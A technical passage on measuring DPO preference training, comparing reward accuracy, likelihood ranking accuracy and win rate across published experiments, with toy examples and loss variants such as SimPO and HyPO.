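Developers rarely see how many pairs the model ranks wrongly during a DPO run, because the usual software does not record it. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, its training library, lists 16 metrics that the DPO trainer logs, two of which are accuracies. `mean_token_accuracy` is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the chosen response. `rewards/accuracies` is reward accuracy, and an older version of the documentation also defines it as reward accuracy.

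The trainer also logs the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The difference between these averages is the average margin, which isn't enough to work out ranking accuracy.

### How the figure can approach 100%

Every reward margin starts at zero, so a pair counts as correct in reward accuracy if its policy margin has grown at all. Suppose reference margins follow the bell curve from the earlier calculation, with a standard deviation of 46.7 nats and 46% of pairs ranked correctly. If training raised every margin by one nat, reward accuracy would be 100%, but ranking accuracy would rise only from 46% to about 47%. With a beta of 0.1, the loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.644.

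Real training does not raise all margins equally, but each pair's own gradient pushes its margin up. A model with enough capacity can therefore reach almost 100% reward accuracy on its training pairs after a few passes.

During the first pass through the data, the logged training accuracy describes pairs that the model has not yet trained on, because the trainer normally calculates it along with the loss, before updating the model on that batch. The accuracy can jump when the second pass begins, because the model has by then trained on every pair once.

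The first logged value should be 0%, apart from rounding errors, though this can look alarming to someone expecting 50%. Before any update, the two implicit rewards in each pair are equal, and the metric counts only pairs in which the chosen response's reward is strictly higher.

### Reward ranking and likelihood ranking on the same pairs

Meng and colleagues compared the two rankings directly on the UltraFeedback training set, using a model trained with DPO. Each pair falls into one of four cells, and the letters stand for the share of pairs in each:

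| | Likelihood ranking correct | Likelihood ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ranking correct | A | B |
| Reward ranking wrong | C | D |

Later papers cite the result as "about 50%" but disagree about what the 50% measures. Some treat it as the share of pairs with a correct likelihood ranking (A + C). Others, including Yuan and colleagues, treat it as the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree (A + D).

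Meng and colleagues write that almost half of the pairs with a correct reward ranking have the wrong likelihood ranking. The 50% is therefore A divided by A + B, which excludes the pairs in the bottom row.

The two other readings differ by C − D, which cannot exceed the share of pairs with a wrong reward ranking. If reward accuracy on the training pairs is close to 100%, all three figures are close to one half. If it were only 80%, ranking accuracy and the rate of agreement could each be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

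The result concerns length-normalised ranking accuracy. It also describes the model only after DPO, and doesn't reveal how many pairs training corrected or spoiled.

The same paper reports that SimPO has a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, but the two figures measure different things. SimPO's reward doesn't use a reference model, so its reward accuracy, unlike DPO's, is the same as its length-normalised ranking accuracy.

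### Perfect training accuracy and better chat scores

Reward accuracy can stop being informative before a model stops improving. Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one pass of DPO. This is almost certainly reward accuracy, since they trained the model with TRL. They took the perfect accuracy as a sign of strong overfitting, but their best model came from three passes of DPO.

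| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10. Each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of just over 1 point, so the first pass of DPO had no clear effect on the win rate. Almost all of the gain came from longer training, when the training accuracy could no longer rise. The loss could still fall because it depends on the size of the reward margins as well as their signs.

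Longer DPO training made the model worse when SFT had lasted more than one pass over the data. GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it tends to favour verbose answers and models trained on its own output. Some of the later gain may therefore reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences.

Long training had a different result in another experiment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, proposed a more cautious version of DPO and compared it with the ordinary one on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, after flipping each training label with a probability of 20%. They left the test labels unchanged. These are the averages for ordinary DPO over eight runs:

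| | After 4 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training labels | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| Loss on test labels | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| Test accuracy | 57.1% | 54.1% |

Liu and colleagues derive their preference probabilities from the implicit reward, so the accuracy they report is presumably reward accuracy. The training loss kept improving while the test results got worse. After eight passes, the test loss was higher than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair a 50% chance. Their own method's test accuracy stayed at about 57.4%.

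The training loss was already a warning sign after four passes, when it was 0.328. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, a model that has learned every true preference but cannot tell which labels are wrong does best by assigning each label an 80% chance of being correct, for an average loss of 0.50. The loss was well below that, so the model had memorised some of the flipped labels.

This does not contradict the Zephyr result. Liu and colleagues did not test the quality of the model's own responses in this experiment, so we don't know whether its writing got worse as test accuracy fell. Their model was also much smaller than Zephyr and was trained for more passes, on data with deliberately corrupted labels. The two experiments show that models can fit their training pairs extremely well and still get very different results elsewhere.

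### Reward accuracy and win rate across many runs

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss on a pair falls to zero once the reward margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of beta for each method and model size, giving 63 combinations.

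Each model was trained with SFT on the same summarisation data, then given one pass of preference training. GPT-4 Turbo judged win rate by comparing each model's sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. Reward accuracy was also measured on held-out data, which tests the metric more fairly than measuring it on the training pairs.

For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but it was entirely due to model size. Larger models classified pairs better and wrote better summaries, so the two measures rose together when the sizes were pooled. Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship within each size, and training loss was no better as a guide to win rate.

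With a sample of 256 posts, a win rate or accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so noise could hide a weak relationship within one model size. But a developer comparing a few runs of the same model would face the same noise, so a relationship that weak would not help much in choosing between them.

Win rate did depend on how far the model had moved from the reference model. As the KL divergence grew, win rate first rose and then fell, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*. It is familiar from RLHF, where a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier research on RLHF:

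$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the share of raters or DPO's beta. If $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

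In runs that allowed a large divergence, win rate peaked after only a quarter of the data, then fell while the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. Penalising length in the training loss did not remove the problem, so longer summaries were not the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH-RLHF.

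Meng and colleagues observed something similar while tuning SimPO, whose loss includes a target for the reward margin. As they raised this target, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept increasing, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

### Good classifiers that write worse responses

In the summarisation study, humans labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the win rates, so disagreement between the two could weaken the link between accuracy and win rate. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human choices, then used it both to relabel the training pairs and to judge win rates.

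Their study compares two ways of training a policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, as DPO normally does. In online training, the policy generates new pairs of responses throughout training, and a smaller preference model, trained on the fixed pairs, labels the better response in each new pair. The main policies had 770 million parameters, and the four tasks covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

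Both versions used the IPO loss, so the study did not test DPO itself. Tang and colleagues expect the results to carry over to DPO because the two losses showed a similar trade-off between KL divergence and performance in earlier experiments.

To use a policy as a classifier, they took its log-probability margin for a pair and subtracted the margin under the SFT model. A positive result counts as a preference for the first response. Since the SFT model was also the reference model, this is reward accuracy without the factor of beta, which doesn't affect the sign. (The formula in their Appendix E omits the logarithm from the SFT term, but the version in the main text has it.)

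The offline policies' accuracy on a sample of 256 training pairs rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies' accuracy stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies had the higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Accuracy also had little correlation with win rate among the offline policies alone.

Online training uses pairs that change as the policy changes, so it can move probability towards better responses without learning to classify the fixed pairs. Its results therefore don't show that better classification makes responses worse. Tang and colleagues make the same point.

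They also tested whether policies could classify pairs of their own responses. None of the policies, including the online ones, did significantly better than guessing. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy would classify such pairs perfectly. An offline policy can therefore classify about two-thirds of its training pairs correctly without doing significantly better than guessing on pairs of its own responses.

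These results come from old, mostly small models. Liu and colleagues measured both accuracy and response quality for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but ordinary DPO and their method had almost the same accuracy (66.5% and 66.6%) and almost the same average score from a separate reward model (0.1238 and 0.1247). These differences are too small to show whether higher accuracy would predict better responses.

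### What reward accuracy leaves out

Reward accuracy ignores the size of each margin. Take any trained policy $\pi$ and define a family of policies that move different distances in the same direction from the reference model:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{t}$$

At $t=0$ this is the reference model, at $t=1$ it is the trained policy, and larger values of $t$ move it further from the reference. Every reward margin is $t$ times the trained policy's margin, so its sign is the same for every positive $t$. Reward accuracy is therefore the same whether the policy has barely moved from the reference or moved much too far.

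A toy case shows how this can produce the rise and fall in win rate. Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. One is good, one is poor, and one is gibberish that it almost never writes. The good and poor responses form the training pair. Training raises the log-probability of the good response by 1 relative to the poor one, but also happens to raise that of the gibberish by 3.

| $t$ | Good | Poor | Gibberish | Reward accuracy |
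|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | all rewards equal |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 2.7% | 43.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.01% | 97.8% | 100% |

The DPO loss also falls from each row of the table to the next, because the margin between the good and the poor response keeps growing. Neither metric reflects the gibberish, because it isn't in any training pair.

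This example assumes that the gibberish becomes more probable, and nothing in the loss on the pair prevents that. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. Their simplest case has three responses and two contradictory labels, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two responses has the same loss as one that almost always produces the third.

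They also trained a small network on a toy task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, though DPO's results varied between runs. The task was deliberately short of data, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is in large models.

Win rate also depends on where the responses in the pairs come from, which reward accuracy doesn't measure. Tang and colleagues trained policies offline on pairs written by a finished online policy. Although these responses were far better than the SFT model's, the new policies improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model itself generally worked better, probably because they are closer to what the policy would write at the start of training, when it still resembles the SFT model.

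### What the log is still good for

Reward accuracy can catch some mistakes in the data, but only if the held-out pairs are correctly labelled. If someone accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the training set, training accuracy will still rise as usual, because the metric uses the same swapped labels as the loss. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out pairs should fall below 50%. If the held-out pairs are swapped too, both figures will look normal while the model learns to prefer the worse responses. Reading a few pairs before training would catch the swap more reliably.

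Reward accuracy can also reveal a broken setup. If it stays at exactly 0% after the first updates, the policy may not be changing, or the software may be comparing the policy with itself. If held-out accuracy stays around 50% while training accuracy rises, the model is probably memorising labels. The HelpSteer2 experiment was moving towards this pattern, although the Zephyr results show that a model can memorise its training pairs and still write better responses.

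The logged rewards contain a rough measure of drift, too. `rewards/chosen` is the average implicit reward of the chosen responses. If those responses resemble what the reference model would write, as they may after SFT on the chosen responses, then

$$-\frac{\text{average chosen reward}}{\beta}\;\approx\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

With a beta of 0.1, an average reward of −2 would mean a divergence of about 20 nats. This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF objective, averaged over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Rafailov and colleagues estimated it on held-out data and found that win rate also rose and then fell as it increased. In their experiments, some decline in the chosen reward accompanied better summaries, so a decline is not a fault in itself.

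A developer cannot locate the peak from the estimate, because the curve differs between model sizes and training methods. To find it, the developer has to sample responses from several checkpoints and judge them. The first checkpoint should come well before the end of the first pass through the data, because some of the Pythia runs had already peaked before that pass ended.

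## Likelihood ranking accuracy as a guide to win rate

Ranking accuracy uses the probabilities that the policy samples from, so one might expect it to track win rate more closely than reward accuracy does. Some recent papers on DPO variants rely on this expectation. *MixDPO* (2026) reports the policy margin on human-labelled pairs alongside win rate because computing the margin requires no sampling or judge, so the result is the same every time. *AMaPO* uses ranking accuracy to monitor training because measuring win rate repeatedly takes a lot of resources.

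### Both metrics during a DPO run

Chen and colleagues tested the connection between ranking accuracy and win rate by training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At several checkpoints, they measured the model's ranking accuracy and had it respond to 500 training prompts. GPT-4, set up as in AlpacaEval, compared these responses with the reference model's. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its win rate should start at about 50%.

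Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the run, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still falling then, so this was not ordinary overfitting. The measurements end at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so a developer who picked that checkpoint would have got a model whose win rate had already dropped from its peak.

Ranking accuracy rose by at most about 5 percentage points in this experiment because DPO reversed few of the wrong rankings. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

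Any two quantities that rise early in training will correlate over that period. Reward accuracy, the logged metric, normally rises early too, but Chen and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. Their run therefore can't show whether ranking accuracy predicts win rate better than reward accuracy does.

### Scaling the reference term

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. They multiplied the reference margin by a factor $\gamma$:

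$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO. Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model from the loss, although training still starts from its weights. A pair's loss is then below 0.693 exactly when the model ranks the pair correctly. Setting $\gamma=2$ doubles the reference margin.

The table shows the effect on two pairs when beta is 0.1. One has a reference margin of −20, like the pair in the worked example, and the other has a reference margin of +20.

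| $\gamma$ | Initial gradient weight, pair at −20 | Initial gradient weight, pair at +20 | Loss at which the −20 pair reverses | Optimal margin for the −20 pair with a 75% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.693 | +11.0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.127 | −9.0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.018 | −29.0 |

At $\gamma=0$, training initially focuses mostly on the wrongly ranked pair, and the optimal policy follows the majority. At $\gamma=2$, it focuses mostly on the pair that is already ranked correctly. The optimal margin for the wrongly ranked pair is then −29, below its starting value of −20, so training on the true votes would make the wrong ranking worse. A larger $\gamma$ gives the reference model more influence, as Chen and colleagues say, but above 1 the loss can also make the policy exaggerate the reference model's preferences rather than just keep the policy closer to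 where it started.

"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports an experiment with a version of DPO in which a factor, γ, scales the reference model's term in the loss. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. The experiment trained a Pythia 2.8B model for each of nine values of γ from 0 to 2, with up to five passes over the data, and measured the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only for the four values of 1.25 and above, which do not include ordinary DPO.

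In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting values, but stopped rising together as the weights moved farther.

### Why the metrics might part

Chen and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. A language model learns most of its writing ability in pretraining. Once the policy is far from the reference model, widening the reward margin further may damage that ability, even as the model gets better at telling the two responses in a pair apart.

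This would fit the results, but the experiments did not test it directly. For example, they did not measure fluency or factual knowledge separately, which would show whether the later checkpoints had lost something the earlier ones still had.

Disagreement between the raters and the judge could produce the same pattern. Ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF measures agreement with Anthropic's crowdworkers, while the win rate depends on GPT-4's judgments. If a model learns to prefer the joke about a "dumpster fire piano" to the warning about damage, its ranking accuracy goes up, but GPT-4 may like its responses less. Tang and colleagues' study avoided this mismatch, but it measured reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy.

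Distance in weights is also hard to interpret because two updates of the same size can change a model's output by very different amounts, depending on which weights they change. Within a single run, distance also tends to grow with training time, so the first experiment cannot separate the effect of moving too far from the effect of training too long. *AMaPO* cites the result as showing that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, but Chen and colleagues did not report KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues reported it, but they compared win rate with reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy.

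Both experiments used one model, one dataset and one automatic judge. They support the claim that ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge during DPO, but they don't establish how far another model would have to move from its reference model before this happened.

### Evidence from other models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a broader test on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, with six settings for each. A reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 433 prompts against responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models.

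One study tracked the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs, and the difference between them, which is a length-normalised policy margin. Runs with larger margins did not reliably produce better responses. With DPO and IPO, very large margins coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through a single pass over UltraFeedback. The best checkpoints usually had middling values for both log-probabilities, rather than the highest for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones.

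This result, from larger models and a different judge, agrees with the later part of the Pythia run. But Shi and colleagues measured the average margin rather than ranking accuracy. Their learning rates were also 10 to 20 times higher than Zephyr's, which may have made the decline come sooner.

Shi and colleagues found a more useful warning sign in the model's next-token probabilities. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over them, first rose and then fell. The fall often began when win probability peaked. They suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability, so the output became more random.

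*AMaPO* reports more favorable evidence for ranking accuracy as a guide to win rate. As beta increased in the paper's own method on Llama-3-8B, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose, peaked at a beta of about 3, and then fell. The paper also reports both measures for three training methods on four models. In the table, the first figure in each cell is ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs, and the second is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

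| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 69.7% / 15.1% | 78.0% / 21.5% | 79.3% / 24.3% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 64.7% / 18.2% | 78.1% / 22.0% | 77.3% / 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 82.2% / 26.8% | 81.4% / 32.1% | 82.9% / 34.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 79.2% / 40.3% | 84.5% / 44.7% | 84.0% / 46.1% |

Each row allows three comparisons between methods, twelve in total. The method with the higher ranking accuracy also has the higher win rate in nine of them. In the other three, the methods' ranking accuracies differ by less than 1 point. Ranking accuracy doesn't help compare different starting models, though. DPO ranks more pairs correctly on Mistral-7B Instruct than on Llama-3-8B Instruct, but has a much lower win rate.

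It isn't clear which definition of ranking accuracy these figures use. *AMaPO* defines it with summed log-probabilities, but says that scores divided by length, like SimPO's, give a difference with the same sign. That isn't always true when the two responses differ in length. Yuan and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3-8B after DPO using summed log-probabilities, well below the 64.7% here. If the figures here are length-normalised, they favour SimPO and AMaPO, which both train on the length-normalised score.

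### When does a better score mean a better win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath take a theoretical approach, asking which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone. They set two conditions. First, when there is only one prompt and the model and the baseline each have only one possible response, the score must increase with the share of raters who prefer the model's response. Second, the score of a mixture of two models must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often the mixture uses each. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

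They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions. Each score averages $h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)$ over the same prompts and responses as the win rate formula given earlier, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy violates the mixture condition. Suppose one policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3% and the rejected one 0.1%, and a second policy gives them 0.1% and 0.2%. The first ranks the pair correctly and scores 1, and the second ranks it wrongly and scores 0, so an even mixture of the two should score one half. But the mixture gives the responses probabilities of 0.2% and 0.15%, so it ranks them correctly and scores 1.

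Zhang and Ranganath then define *win rate-correspondence*. An objective $\mathcal{O}$, written so that higher is better, has this property if every improvement in it also improves the win rate $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{O}(\theta)>\mathcal{O}(\theta')\;\Rightarrow\;\phi(\theta)>\phi(\theta')$$

For DPO, the objective is the negative of the loss. It lacks this property for two separate reasons.

#### Responses outside the pairs

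The first reason is that the DPO loss covers only the responses in the pairs, as in the earlier gibberish example. A similar example, again with three possible responses to a prompt (A, B and C), shows the effect on ranking accuracy. The dataset contains one pair, with A chosen over B, so the loss does not cover C. Among raters, 75% prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and beta is 1.

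| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Policy margin | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 59% | 1% | −0.39 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Early in training | 48% | 50% | 2% | −0.04 | 0.534 | 51.6% |
| Late in training | 30% | 20% | 50% | +0.41 | 0.373 | 29.7% |

At first, the policy margin and the win rate both rise. By the last row, A and B are both less likely than under the reference model. B's likelihood has fallen more, so the ranking is now correct and the loss is at its lowest. But half of the responses are now C, which almost nobody likes, and the win rate has dropped to about 30%.

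Sampling the training pairs from the reference model would not help much, because only about 2% of them would include C. Sampling new pairs from the policy during training would reveal the problem, because C would appear more and more often. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could use the point at which win rate and ranking accuracy diverge to decide when to add fresh pairs from the current model.

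#### A loss that measures prediction

The second reason applies even if every pair comes from the current policy and the baseline, with votes in their true proportions. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit reward predicts the votes, not how often the model wins. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which 90% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The original model rarely gives the best response, A. The table compares this model with two possible results of training, again with a beta of 1.

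| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the original | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| First policy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 51% | 1 of 3 |
| Second policy | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.86 | 78% | 2 of 3 |

(The appendix to the paper gives losses of 0.51 and 0.78 for the two policies, and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67. The figures in the table follow from the paper's own formulas. Since 0.51 and 0.78 match the win rates calculated this way, the appendix probably has some numbers in the wrong place. The order of the two policies is the same either way.)

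The second policy is far better, but its loss is higher than the original model's. It has made B so unlikely that its implicit reward predicts that 99.6% of raters would prefer C to B, when most prefer B. The loss penalises this error heavily, but the error barely affects the win rate because the policy almost never writes B and A is much better than both B and C.

Ranking accuracy is a better guide than the loss here because it puts the second policy first. It does better partly because the three pairs cover every possible response. Even with full coverage, ranking accuracy can be misleading because it ignores the size of each margin. A policy that gives A 35%, B 33% and C 32% ranks all three pairs correctly but has a win rate of only 60%.

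A single counterexample is enough to show that an objective lacks win rate-correspondence, so the proof that DPO lacks it doesn't show how often DPO training makes the loss and win rate move in opposite directions. Having the property also doesn't guarantee good results. RLHF has a version of it that allows for the KL penalty, but in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia 2.8B, RLHF fell well short of the win rates its optimal policy should reach. They attribute this to difficulties in optimisation. On one of their datasets, DPO came close to its expected win rate when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was strong, but not when it was weak.

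The practical advice is to choose checkpoints by win rate rather than loss. The theory also helps explain why stopping DPO very early can work well, even without signs of overfitting.

### Growing margins in arithmetic training

Arithmetic answers can be checked without a judge. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) mainly study whether a model can learn from questions it already answers reliably, but one of their experiments uses long sums that Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually gets wrong. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of its own answers, with a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

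In one version, they picked both answers at random. In the other, the model compared its own answers, and they paired the correct answer it rated highest with the incorrect one it rated lowest. The margin grew throughout training in both versions. Before training, the model answered 10.6% of test questions correctly on a single try. With random pairs, that share levelled off halfway through and ended at 29.6%. With self-judged pairs, it kept rising until three-quarters of the way through and ended at 34.9%.

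Hiss and colleagues suggest that the later growth on random pairs was overfitting. They tested accuracy at only four checkpoints, so the timing is approximate. Accuracy levelled off but did not fall, so this failure is milder than the one in the Pythia run. The paper describes the margin as a difference in the policy's log-probabilities in the text and as the implicit reward margin in the figure caption, but either would show the same growth.

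The size of the reward margin was no better a guide to which training data worked best. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Hiss and colleagues trained the same model on pairs of correct answers, ranked in different ways. The margin grew largest when the chosen answer had the lowest average token entropy, meaning the model was most certain as it wrote it. Training on these pairs raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.2%. When a stronger model picked the better answer, the margin was smaller but accuracy reached 75.5%. The entropy labels probably produced a larger margin because they come from the model's own token probabilities, which makes them easy to fit.

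## Training objectives designed to correct likelihood rankings

To test whether wrong rankings cause worse responses, researchers can change the loss so that training corrects more rankings, then check whether the model writes better. This is more direct than following one training run, which can't show the cause because everything else about the model changes at the same time. Researchers have proposed several such losses since 2024. Most of them change other things too, so experiments that remove one component at a time are more informative than the overall scores. Unless stated otherwise, win rates in this section are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2.

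### Dropping the reference model

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. It also asks the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\mu\Big)$$

Meng and colleagues got good results with a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a target margin of 0.5 to 1.5. In the worked pair, the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token before training. With a beta of 2 and a target margin of 1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the loss starts at 0.693. SimPO trains for length-normalised ranking accuracy, since its loss does not use the summed margin, which is −20 for this pair.

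SimPO beat DPO on all four of the models that Meng and colleagues started from, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. In the *AMaPO* comparison, it also had the higher ranking accuracy on three of the four models. This fits the idea that better rankings lead to better responses, but the picture changes when parts of SimPO are removed:

| Training loss | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
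|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with a target margin of zero | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO directly trains the summed policy margin, which determines ordinary ranking accuracy. Its win rate is then below DPO's on both models, and Meng and colleagues found that it wrote long, repetitive text. On Mistral-7B Base, the target margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO, although a correct ranking needs only a margin above zero.

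The same study tests two older methods that train on the policy's own ranking without a reference model. RRHF compares average log-probabilities, and its ranking loss is zero once the chosen response has the higher average. Contrastive preference optimization compares summed log-probabilities. Both methods add an SFT term. They scored below DPO on all four models, RRHF by 1.5 to 9.0 points and the contrastive method by 3.0 to 11.4. These comparisons don't include ranking accuracy, so the two methods may have corrected few rankings, but the results show that training on the policy's own ranking isn't enough to improve responses.

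### Ignoring the reference only where it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues make a smaller change in their method, HyPO. It keeps the reference margin when the reference model ranks the pair correctly and replaces it with zero otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

These objectives aim to keep the gradient from fading while a pair is still ranked wrongly, a problem called premature satisfaction. The table shows the gradient weight for the pair in the worked example, with a reference margin of −20 and a beta of 0.1.

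| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| −10 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| +10 | 0.047 | 0.269 |

HyPO's weight is 2.7 times DPO's at a policy margin of −10, where training ended in the original example. The two losses are identical on any pair that the reference model ranks correctly.

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO by training the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method, using the settings from Zephyr's DPO training for both. HyPO ranked 60.4% of the evaluation pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time (the repeated figure is a coincidence). The benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the preference is unlikely to be chance.

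The HyPO result is the best-controlled evidence that correcting rankings can help, since only one term in the loss differs. But it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because HyPO also gives wrongly ranked pairs a larger share of the gradient and lets the policy move further from the reference model on them. Either change could improve responses by itself. The result also comes from only one training run per method.

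The main benchmark results for HyPO use two additions. One is a better reference model, which Yuan and colleagues first trained with SimPO. The other is an extra margin of 10 nats that the policy must gain on every pair. They removed these in turn for Llama-3-8B, and averaged the change over the raw and length-controlled win rates of the Base and Instruct models:

| Version | Average change from full HyPO |
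|---|---|
| Without the extra margin | −1.5 points |
| Without the better reference | −4.1 points |
| Without either | −4.2 points |
| Standard DPO | −8.9 points |

HyPO's change to negative reference margins accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points that separate full HyPO from DPO. The extra margin and the better reference together add the other 4.2 points. Nearly all of that gain depends on the better reference, since the extra margin adds only 0.1 points with the ordinary one. The table has no row for standard DPO with the better reference, so it doesn't show how much HyPO's change to negative margins would improve on that combination.

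### Adding pressure to wrongly ranked pairs

Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and add a reward for ranking the labelled pairs correctly. The new term is a constant $\lambda$ times the average policy margin. From this they derive a version of the DPO loss with a target for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

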